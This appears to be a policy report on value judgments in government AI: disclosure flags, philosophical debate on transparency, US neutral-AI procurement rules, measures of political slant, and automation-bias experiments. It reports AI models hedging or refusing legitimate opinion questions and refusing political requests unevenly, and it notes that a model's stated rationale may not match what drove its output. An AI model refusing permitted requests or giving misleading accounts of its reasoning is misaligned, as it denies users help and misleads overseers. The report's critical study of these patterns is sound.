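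Fisher and colleagues' tests of language models suggest that this danger is real. They turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions that they thought deserved a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that is long out of date, gave a range of viewpoints 68.8 per cent of the time and avoided the question another 16.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered directly 64.6 per cent of the time. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o also classified the responses and human checks of a sample produced only 75 per cent agreement. Human rights are values, not facts, but governments have formally endorsed them. A government chatbot that hedged on whether everyone deserves a fair hearing would misreport its government's commitments.

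The remedy is to flag only the part of an answer that depends on values. An answer about how often a vaccine causes a serious reaction should give the rate and its uncertainty without a flag, because the question is factual. Whether schools should require the vaccine is a question of values, so that part of an answer should carry a flag. If an answer mixes the two, the agency should rewrite it to separate them before deciding what to flag.

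### Whether openness costs trust

A more radical objection, from the philosophy of science, is that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Stephen John argued this in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018). Moore (2018) explains the reasoning in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*. Someone who believes an expert relies on the premises that she should accept claims that meet scientific standards and that scientific institutions work well enough for this claim to have met them. Many people judge the second premise by a mistaken idea of how scientists work, so when they see how scientists actually work, they may reject sound claims.

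The main example is "Climategate", in which climate scientists' emails became public in 2009, shortly before an international climate summit. One email mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". According to Moore, the emails showed nothing like fraud, but they looked damning to people who did not know how scientists talk among themselves. John concludes that experts may "well-lead" the public, which means glossing over complications so that people believe what the evidence best supports.

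The same could happen to a government system. Many people may believe that a good algorithm contains no values. If they learn that this one does, they might reject a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers it assists. Scrutiny can also distort the work. Moore cites the economist Andrea Prat, who argued that investors get worse results when they make fund managers explain their strategy than when they look only at returns, because the managers start doing what looks sensible. Similarly, a department that has to publish its measure of fairness might pick the one that is easiest to defend in a sentence.

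Moore replies that well-leading works only while the audience is unaware of it and already trusts the experts, so it can't help an institution that people already suspect. Governments often face suspicion, and journalists obtained Smart Check's model and results. Moore also argues that outsiders can improve expert work, as AIDS activists did when they challenged the design of clinical trials, and that people seldom judge experts on their own. They rely on "trust proxies" such as parliamentary inquiries, newspapers and campaign groups. An agency can therefore publish the full design for auditors and claimants' organisations, and give the ordinary reader a sentence or two.

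Other philosophers have defended openness. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's position, and Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, argues that its weakness becomes clear once journalists are considered. *Lying increases trust in science* accepts that openness about bad news lowers trust, but proposes correcting the public's idealised view of science so that lying no longer increases trust.

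John's argument is hard to apply to thresholds for another reason. He wants to stop people from wrongly rejecting sound claims, and a threshold is not a claim that could be sound or unsound in that way. A claimant who trusts the department less after learning that it chose to delay more honest people has corrected trust that was partly unwarranted. John's argument is more persuasive for factual outputs, where a list of modelling choices could make a reliable estimate look arbitrary. How much a flag reduces trust in practice is an empirical question, and experiments on scientists who state their values have so far produced conflicting results.

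### Leaving the values to someone else

Disclosure would matter much less if a system could report the evidence and let other people supply the values. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that even scientists cannot do this. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians make the same choice when they pick a level of significance, and Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the customary levels. He thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgments, and that ignoring those judgments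 leaves part of the scientific method uncontrolled.

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, then scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because they cannot know what people will use them for. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want it for children and a vet for pet monkeys. The laboratory cannot give a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" that suits both, but it can give a probability that both can use.

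Suppose, using invented numbers, that the batch has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing live virus. If the doctor thinks injecting contaminated vaccine is 10,000 times as bad as withholding a good dose, she should reject any batch with a chance above about 0.01 per cent. If the vet thinks it is 100 times as bad, his limit is about 1 per cent. The doctor should therefore reject the batch and the vet should use it, even though they agree about the evidence.

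Rudner had anticipated this argument. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.1 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.1 per cent, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his account looked nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without giving the probability that they are true.

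Government advisers have less freedom in how they report findings than the laboratory scientists Jeffrey describes. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for these advisers, partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists must report results. An adviser who has to choose among "low", "medium" and "high" must decide how to rate a borderline case, and she will reasonably choose the rating that would do less harm if it were wrong.

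#### A scoring tool

Jeffrey's approach suits a scoring tool fairly well. The tool can show an official that a claim has a 30 per cent chance of containing an overpayment, without calling it "high risk". This removes the threshold from the model but not the earlier choices, so the official still has to ask what counted as an overpayment and who labelled the past cases. The number must also be a true probability, which Smart Check's scores were not.

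A larger problem is deciding whose values to use. Jeffrey's doctor and vet make separate decisions with separate aims, whereas benefits officials all act for the same department. At that 30 per cent chance, an official who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful investigation would investigate, but one who thinks the errors equally bad would not. If officials applied their own values, a claimant's treatment would depend on which official handled her file. The department should therefore set one threshold and say what it is. Separating the probability from the threshold is still worthwhile because it shows that the probability came from data and the threshold from policy, and it lets a new minister change the policy without retraining the model.

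#### A chatbot

With a chatbot, the approach works only in part, because an answer in prose has no threshold to remove. A developer could attach a probability to each statement, but choosing, ordering and wording the statements would still involve judgments. The nearest equivalent is a conditional answer. If a user asks whether a town should adopt a 20-mile-an-hour limit, a chatbot could estimate the effects on injuries and journey times, and add that people who care most about injuries have more reason to support the limit. This leaves the final weighing to the user, but whoever designed the answer has already decided which effects to list, and may have left out others, such as the effect on ambulance crews. The problem hardly arises with questions about eligibility, where the user wants to know what the rules are.

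#### Politicians as the users

Caputo proposes a division of labour close to Jeffrey's, with democratic institutions in place of the doctor and the vet. He sorts government decisions into three kinds: routine cases under fairly definite criteria, technical rules such as air-quality standards, and prominent trade-offs between values, such as privacy against security. He is optimistic about AI in routine cases. For the trade-offs between values, however, he argues that no technical system, however capable, can supply democratic authority. He thinks AI should set out the options in these cases and identify who would win and lose, but leave the decision to people.

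This is sensible, but a list of winners and losers can steer a debate, just as the conditional answer can. Caputo acknowledges that developers would have to guard against this. His categories also overlap. A tool that screens benefit claims handles routine cases, but setting its threshold involves a trade-off between values. For such tools, he would require agencies to explain in the official record of a decision how they set value-laden parameters, such as the error rates they tolerate. People should write that explanation because, as he also warns, a language model can produce a plausible rationale that has little to do with what drove its output.

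### Approximating neutrality

A system that cannot avoid values altogether may still be more or less neutral. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. They give several reasons why complete neutrality is out of reach, besides the point that inaction favours the stronger side. The political centre is itself a position, and the ideal of neutrality favours particular values such as tolerance. Models also vary their answers, so a model that is balanced on average can still favour one side in a given reply.

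| Technique | What the developer does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Makes the system decline the question | Useful information and the user's control |
| Avoidance | Offers related facts without an answer | Clarity and the user's control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents every reasonable view | Clarity, and safety if weak views gain credibility |
| Output transparency | Labels the bias in an answer | Fairness and safety, because the bias remains |
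| Uniform neutrality | Gives consistent answers whoever asks | Personalisation |
| Reflective neutrality | Matches each user's own leaning | Fairness, and exposure to opposing views |
| System transparency | Publishes the system's general biases and their sources | Fairness and safety, because the biases can still influence users |
| Neutrality through diversity | Relies on many systems with different leanings | Clarity and safety, as systems may conflict or mislead |

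Fisher and colleagues rate each technique for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none meets all five criteria. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control. It also suits government best, because public bodies have a duty to treat like cases alike. Reflective neutrality suits government worst, since a tax office should not describe the same tax differently to left-wing and right-wing callers. Diversity among AI systems helps citizens little when they have only one tax office to use.

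Neither kind of transparency makes the output fair. A label leaves the slant in place, so an agency should remove any unwanted slant it can before considering disclosure. The impossibility of complete neutrality also does not justify a notice on every output, because a general notice that no output is neutral gives the reader no information about the one she is reading.

Fisher and colleagues also accept that a narrower neutrality may be achievable. A rule is neutral in its justification if the reasons for it do not assume that one way of life is better than another. This is close to public reason. A department could honestly claim this kind of neutrality for a fraud threshold that it had defended on grounds of public money and prompt payment. The threshold would still favour some people's interests over others', so the department should say that its claim applies only to its reasons, not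 to the results.

### Which choices to disclose

Whether an output needs a flag depends first on the kind of dispute behind it. If the dispute is factual, the system should present the evidence and indicate how uncertain it is.

If the dispute is about values, it matters whose choice it was. Some choices belong to the user. For example, a parent comparing two childcare schemes needs to know the terms of each, and a chatbot that recommended one would be making the decision for her. Other choices belong to the department, whose staff need to know what it chose. If nobody made the choice, as with some of a language model's groupings, a flag can't truthfully attribute it to anyone, so the responsible official should either change the grouping or adopt it as her own.

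Whether the person who made the choice had the authority to make it also matters. If a minister approved the threshold, the agency can tell the officials who apply it what the policy is and where it came from, and publish both for the people it affects. If a contractor left the threshold at the software's default, claimants would learn from a flag that nobody with the authority to delay them had decided to do so. The agency should have someone with that authority make the choice before it uses the tool.

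## Rules that require neutral AI, and how neutrality is measured

US agencies deciding what to disclose must also follow a federal policy that, since July 2025, has required the language models they buy to be neutral. The policy began with an executive order. The White House budget office then told agencies how to apply it, and the government's central purchasing agency wrote a contract clause. European and Canadian rules rely more on duties to explain decisions.

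### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the ideological neutrality principle, it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

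The neutrality principle also forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless those judgments "are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ..." (Federal Register, 2025). A model may write a partisan speech for a user who asks for one. It may apparently also apply a judgment the user did not ask for, as long as she can easily find out about it.

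Suppose a vendor instructs its model to give extra weight to moving claimants into work whenever it compares welfare policies. If that judgment counts as ideological and the vendor hides it, the vendor breaches the order. If the vendor discloses the weighting and who chose it in every comparison, the judgment is about as accessible as it could be. A value flag therefore seems to satisfy this part of the order, while a general disclaimer does not, because it doesn't name the judgment.

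The order also accepts a weaker form of disclosure than a flag. Section 4 directs the budget office to let vendors show transparency about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documentation. A vendor could argue that publishing a system prompt on its website is enough, even if no benefits officer looks for it. That reading fits section 4 but stretches the meaning of "readily accessible", and it would leave most users no better informed.

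An agency could still object to a model whose disclosed judgment distorted the facts, because the exception for disclosure applies only to the ban on encoded judgments, not to the requirements to be truthful and nonpartisan. The ban also covers only what developers do on purpose. A slant that a model picks up from its training data without anyone intending it falls outside the ban, but it may mislead users just as much.

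### What agencies ask vendors for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), is usually called M-26-04. Every new solicitation for a language model must now include terms on the two principles, and agencies should add such terms to existing contracts where practicable. OMB lists documents that agencies must request and others that they may request if the planned use calls for more assurance. The last column of the table shows what a reviewer looking for value judgments could learn from each.

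| Item | Must or may request | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Must | Which uses the developer forbids |
| Model, system or data card | Must | How the developer trained and tested the model, in summary |
| User guides | Must | How to use the product, and little about values |
| A way for users to report bad outputs | Must | Nothing before purchase, but possibly a good deal afterwards |
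| System prompts | May | How the model should answer when a question is open to interpretation |
| Bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics | May | Where the developer looked for slant and what it found |
| Content filters | May | Which outputs the vendor blocks |
| Changes by a reseller | May | Which choices someone added after the developer had finished |

The compulsory documents contain little information about values. The system prompt and the bias tests are much more useful, but an agency gets them only if it asks. OMB suggests that models for the public may need more documentation, and that a tool for summarising cybersecurity incidents raises concerns about truthfulness more than ideology. It also advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Reviewers lose little by not having the weights,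 because they could not identify a value judgment from them anyway.

M-26-04 applies to any language model that an agency buys, except in national security systems, where OMB encourages but does not require agencies to follow it. For free open-source models, agencies need only have a procedure for checking them. Agencies decide whether to apply the rules to models they build and to other kinds of AI. OMB's advice on those other kinds covers only tools that generate images, voice and similar content. The rules therefore probably would not cover a model that scores benefit claims for fraud, even though its threshold for flagging claims may affect more people than anything a chatbot writes about politics.

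The memorandum also tells agencies to describe the relevant requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment. This helps an agency end a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. It could also help the government bring a case under the False Claims Act, which requires proof of materiality and allows triple damages when a contractor knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A vendor that promises neutrality may therefore take on more risk than one that documents what its model does.

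Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, so its requirements would remain after the instructions for applying them lapsed.

### The GSA contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which other agencies buy goods and services, so its standard terms reach many vendors. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of an AI clause, published on 6 March, would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure their systems followed the principles. The draft covered all kinds of AI, not just language models, and named DEI as an example of ideological dogma.

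This draft repeated the ban on intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments but left out the exception for judgments that are readily accessible to the user, so a contractor who disclosed such a judgment on every screen would still have broken the clause. The draft would also have let the government test systems at any time with its own benchmarks, which it would not have had to show the contractor. If the government ended the contract over bias, it could have charged the contractor for the cost of removing the system.

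The revised draft of 17 June applied only to language models that process government data. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the neutrality provision was the only part that became stricter. Contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, so they could no longer answer a complaint by pointing to reasonable commercial practice. GSA dropped the mention of DEI and listed ways ideological content might enter a model, including the choice of training data, the system prompt and retrieved documents. GSA would still keep its benchmarks secret unless it cited biased AI as grounds for acting against a contractor.

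Many contractors resell or adapt a model that another company trained, and they objected that they could not ensure what the rule required. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that such firms have no access to the developer's training data or internal tests. They could document only their own work, such as the prompts they wrote and samples of the output. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that the data company Palantir went further and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. GSA had received more than 75 comments when the comment period closed on 3 August.

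GSA released the final text at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that GSA had removed most of the neutrality provision, including the ban on encoding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model that prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users seek factual information, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty.

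| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI of any kind | Language models that process government data | Language models and products built on them that the government buys |
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality and accuracy | "Ensure" both | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity |
| Ban on encoding partisan judgments | Yes, with no exception for disclosure | Yes | No |
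| Government tests | At any time, with secret benchmarks | At any time, with benchmarks revealed only if the government cites bias against the contractor | For bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things |

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use it in contracts before writing it into regulation. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that GSA planned to include the clause in the 6 November update of its main set of pre-negotiated contracts, and that a formal rulemaking will follow. GSA has not announced dates for it.

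The order remains in force even though GSA softened its contract clause. If the government asks, contractors must still supply documents on their testing against the "unbiased AI principles", which the clause no longer lists. They must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, and the government can suspend a model at any time. M-26-04 requires contract terms on ideological neutrality, so an agency that relies on GSA's wording alone may need to add some. Those terms should include the order's exception for judgments that are accessible to the user, because otherwise the contract could penalise a vendor for a value flag that the order allows.

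### Whether the rules take a side

Critics argue that rules against ideology can themselves be ideological, and the order's description of DEI gives them some evidence. The order, as quoted in the explainer *AI Meets DEI*, describes DEI as including the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, and calls it "an existential threat to reliable AI". Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly a factual question on which researchers disagree, and what employers should do about it is partly a question of values. The order takes a position on both by listing the concept among the threats to reliability, and it names no comparable idea from the political right.

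Critics also object that the wording is vague. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other advocacy groups told GSA that the June draft did not explain how developers should implement or measure terms such as "objectivity" (EPIC, 2026). They warned that an administration could use undefined terms and its own benchmarks to push developers to change their models to suit its politics. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant in the final clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought this shorter clause left less room for political weaponization, but that an official could still use it to put pressure on a vendor.

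The order's defenders say that it protects accuracy. David Sacks, who designed the order with Sriram Krishnan, told reporters that models would have to meet "a standard of truthfulness" and not sacrifice it to ideology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Defenders could point to a real failure in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, and Google apologised and suspended the feature. They can add that the order's general wording protects conservatives and liberals alike, that users may still ask for partisan material, and that a government is entitled to choose what it buys.

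The Gemini example supports the truth-seeking principle better than the neutrality one. A picture that misrepresents who served in a historical army is inaccurate, so a rule requiring accuracy would be enough to prohibit it. Naming DEI in the neutrality principle only singles it out. The later documents are less open to this criticism. OMB quoted the principle without the words "such as DEI", and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that the guidance uses "woke" only when citing the order's title and otherwise reads like rules for high-risk contracts.

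The objection to secret tests is harder to answer. If GSA asked a model 200 questions about left-wing ideas and none about right-wing ones, the results could show slant in only one direction, and no outsider would know why. Secrecy has a purpose, since a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them. GSA could keep most of that benefit by publishing only its method and a sample of the questions. Both parties have reason to want this, because the next administration will inherit the same powers.

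### How researchers measure slant

An early approach was to give models political questionnaires and plot their answers from left to right. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models gave different answers when they were not forced to pick an option, and that small changes of wording also altered the results. Questionnaires also don't reflect how officials use models, which is mostly to explain, summarise and draft.

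Paired prompts come closer to that kind of work. A tester writes the same request from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay on why the Democrats' health policy is better and one for an essay on why the Republicans' is. She compares the two answers for length, depth, quality of evidence and willingness to help. If one essay has three detailed paragraphs and the other has a few bullet points and a warning, the model has treated the sides differently. The tester doesn't have to decide which policy is better, but she does have to assume that the two requests deserve equal treatment. That is reasonable for health policy but not when one request asks the model to defend a false claim.

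Testers also use these pairs to measure refusal rates. They count how often a model declines requests from each side and compare the two rates, which is more informative than the overall rate. For example, a model that refuses 3 of 100 left-leaning requests and 9 of 100 right-leaning ones refuses right-leaning requests three times as often, though its overall refusal rate is only 6 per cent.

Other researchers measure neutrality by asking people how slanted a model's answers seem. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans assess how 24 models from eight companies answered 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Democrats saw this slant too, though less strongly than Republicans did.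 Respondents saw the strongest left-leaning slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's, which they rated close to neutral. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, ranked second, although the company claims to be unbiased. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant.

Using raters from both parties guards against the suspicion that the testers' own politics decided the outcome. If Democrats and Republicans agree that an answer favours Democrats, the finding is hard to dismiss. But many Republicans may see slant even in a correct statement that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, and a developer could raise its model's score with them by hedging. Under the order, that model would then do worse on truth-seeking. These ratings are therefore most useful on questions of values, and testers should first check factual answers against the evidence.

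*IssueBench* (2025), also by Röttger and colleagues, is a larger test without human raters that supports the same conclusion. It combined 212 political issues with thousands of templates from real user requests, such as "write a blog about", to make 2.49 million prompts. The researchers recorded which stance each of ten models took when the prompt didn't ask for one. The models' stances were strikingly similar, and on a subset of issues all ten were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. An agency that switches vendors to avoid slant may therefore get a model with the same slant.

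### What the developers report

Developers have their own policies on even-handedness. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, models should by default take an objective point of view and describe the significant views on contested topics, without false balance on matters of fact. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across political divides. By default, Claude should keep its opinions to itself where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Both policies separate facts from values roughly as an agency needs to, though a model may not behave as its developer intends.

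In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of its own, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. Its staff wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with a version of each from five positions that ran from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- inflaming it
- giving political opinions as the model's own
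- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but showed more bias on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses in normal use showed signs of political bias. That percentage covers all responses, including those to requests for recipes and computer code, so it is weak evidence of neutrality on political questions. An agency whose chatbot answers questions about immigration policy needs the rate among political answers.

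Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* followed in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts across 150 topics and nine kinds of task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Of Anthropic's own models, Claude Opus 4.1 treated the two sides alike in 95 per cent of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. All these models are now out of date, so the figures are more useful for judging the method than for choosing a vendor.

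Results on the same test depend heavily on the measure. Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 per cent of pairs but acknowledged opposing arguments in only 28 per cent of its answers, compared with 31 per cent for Llama 4. Both results are possible because a model that writes an equally one-sided essay for each party treats the parties alike, even though each essay gives its reader only one side. Acknowledging opposing arguments may matter more for a government chatbot, because each user sees only one answer.

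### How far to trust a vendor's own results

A developer that tests its own model chooses the topics, the scoring rules and the grader. Anthropic tried to check its grader by having other models repeat the grading. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of samples, while human graders agreed with each other on only 85 per cent. This shows that the models grade consistently, but not that they grade correctly, since models with the same biases might overlook the same faults. *IssueBench* suggests that models do share biases. Anthropic also published its prompts and method, so a sceptical agency can rerun the test with a grader of its choice.

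Companies can also choose which results to report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined a popular public ranking of chatbots and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will report a higher score than its typical version would get. The study concerned general quality, not political bias, but nothing prevents companies from doing the same with bias scores.

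Agencies also cannot count on the compulsory documents to fill the gap. M-26-04 relies heavily on model and system cards, and developers decide how much detail to include in them. Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores leading developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

A vendor's results are still worth requesting because they show what the vendor thought to test, and critics can check a published score. Their main weakness for a government buyer is that they describe the vendor's standard product, while an agency adds its own system prompt, documents and filters. The agency should therefore run paired prompts on the finished system, using the questions its users ask, and have people from both parties read a sample of the answers. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the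 model.

### A model that passes and still carries a value judgment

Even a perfect neutrality score would not address most value judgments. A benefits department might ask a language model to read claims and recommend which to investigate. One team might write a system prompt that tells the model to recommend an investigation "if there is a realistic chance of an overpayment", while another team using the same model might write "if an overpayment is more likely than not".

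The department gives both versions a paired-prompt test, and both score 100 per cent. Each version writes equally good essays for stricter and for looser fraud checks, and refuses neither request. The testers then submit pairs of claims that differ only in whether the claimant volunteers for the Democrats or the Republicans, and the recommendations match every time.

The department now runs them on 250 claims, each with a 30 per cent chance of containing an overpayment. Suppose the model estimates those chances correctly and treats 30 per cent as realistic.

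| | "Realistic chance" | "More likely than not" |
|---|---|---|
| Paired essays | Even-handed | Even-handed |
| Claims with the party swapped | Same recommendation | Same recommendation |
| Claims investigated | 250 | 0 |
| Wrongly investigated | 175 | 0 |
| Overpayments missed | 0 | 75 |

Under Elkan's rule for thresholds, the first version is right only if a missed overpayment is more than 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful investigation, and the second is right only if it is less than 2.3 times as bad. The paired-prompt test cannot distinguish the two versions, because it measures differences in how a model treats two political sides, and both versions treat the sides the same.

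The order probably wouldn't cover the judgment either, because the department, not the developer, wrote the instruction, and few people would call "a realistic chance" a partisan phrase.

To find the judgment, a tester has to vary the evidence in the claim instead of the politics. She can submit a series of files with increasingly strong evidence of an overpayment and record where the recommendation changes. If the model starts recommending investigation when the chance of an overpayment is between 20 and 25 per cent, its threshold implies that a missed overpayment is three to four times as bad as a wrongful investigation. The department can then decide whether it agrees with that ratio and, if it does, state it in a value flag.

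## Advising officials who may rely too much on the system

Once a department has chosen a threshold and written a value flag, the official who reads the recommendation still has to decide how much weight to give it. She may follow it too readily, ignore it when it is right, or follow it for some claimants and not for others. Researchers who study government decisions have more often found people overriding the advice than following it too readily, which is the danger policy debate has concentrated on.

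### How researchers test for automation bias

Automation bias can lead an official to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both errors in aviation and in monitoring tasks, and cites evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis with AI. It adds that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

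The simplest way to test for over-reliance is to give advice to some people and not to others. If the first group's decisions move towards the advice, the advice influenced them, but this need not be a bias, since good advice ought to change some decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, argue for a stricter test in which participants also see evidence that contradicts the advice and have to choose between them. The comparison group should get the same advice from a human expert, because people may defer to any number that seems to come from an authority.

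An agency adding a score where officials had none needs to know how decisions change compared with no advice, while one replacing human assessors with a model needs the comparison with human advice. Finding that people give both sources the same weight doesn't prove that they weigh either one correctly, because they could be overrating both.

Researchers can count errors when a task has a right answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public on easy questions where an AI system had given wrong advice. The estimated chance of an automation-bias error was 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Military training may explain the gap, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

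### Three Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to act as board members of a Dutch secondary school that could keep only two of its three new teachers. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

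The scores always conflicted with the written evaluations. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst evaluation, and in some versions she had the best. Participants who dismissed her were therefore following the score against the written evidence. The design resembles the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite a good record.

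The second and third experiments also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For half the participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. For the rest, she had a typical Dutch name. This part of the analysis included only participants of Dutch descent.

In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give the 95 per cent confidence interval.

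| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Followed the algorithm's score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the consultants' score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Odds ratio, algorithm against consultants | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |
| Followed a low score for a Moroccan-Dutch teacher | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |
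| Followed a low score for a Dutch teacher | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Odds ratio, Moroccan-Dutch against Dutch | – | 1.50 (0.95–2.40) | 0.57 (0.35–0.91) |

None of the experiments found automation bias. Citizens treated the two sources almost identically, and civil servants were less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm. In every group, more than three-quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead of following the score.

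These results have limits. Even with the two citizen samples combined, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more, so they may have missed a slight preference for algorithms. The decision also had no right answer, and someone who believed the claim of 95 per cent accuracy could sensibly have followed the score. Participants made a single decision with a tool they had never used. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that pilots and doctors may defer more because they have long experience of reliable automation, and that officials could come to defer more too.

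The evidence for selective adherence is weaker than the term's popularity suggests. The result in the second experiment is statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers planned in advance (p = 0.04), but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.08). Most of the difference came from the group with human advice, where participants followed the low score for 12.9 per cent of Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 6.2 per cent of Dutch ones, compared with 11.6 and 10.6 per cent in the group advised by the algorithm. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence that people follow *algorithms* selectively, and among civil servants the effect of the name was reversed. It also doesn't show that algorithms reduce the bias, because the gap between the two groups' patterns could be due to chance.

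### The childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' answers to the childcare benefits scandal, which was in the news at the time. The Dutch tax authority had flagged risky applications with an algorithm that used nationality as an input, and employees checked the flagged files by hand. They wrongly accused many families of fraud, mostly those with dual nationality, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt. The data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the employees' investigations had been discriminatory. A parliamentary report came out in December 2020, the government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the civil servants answered the survey in February.

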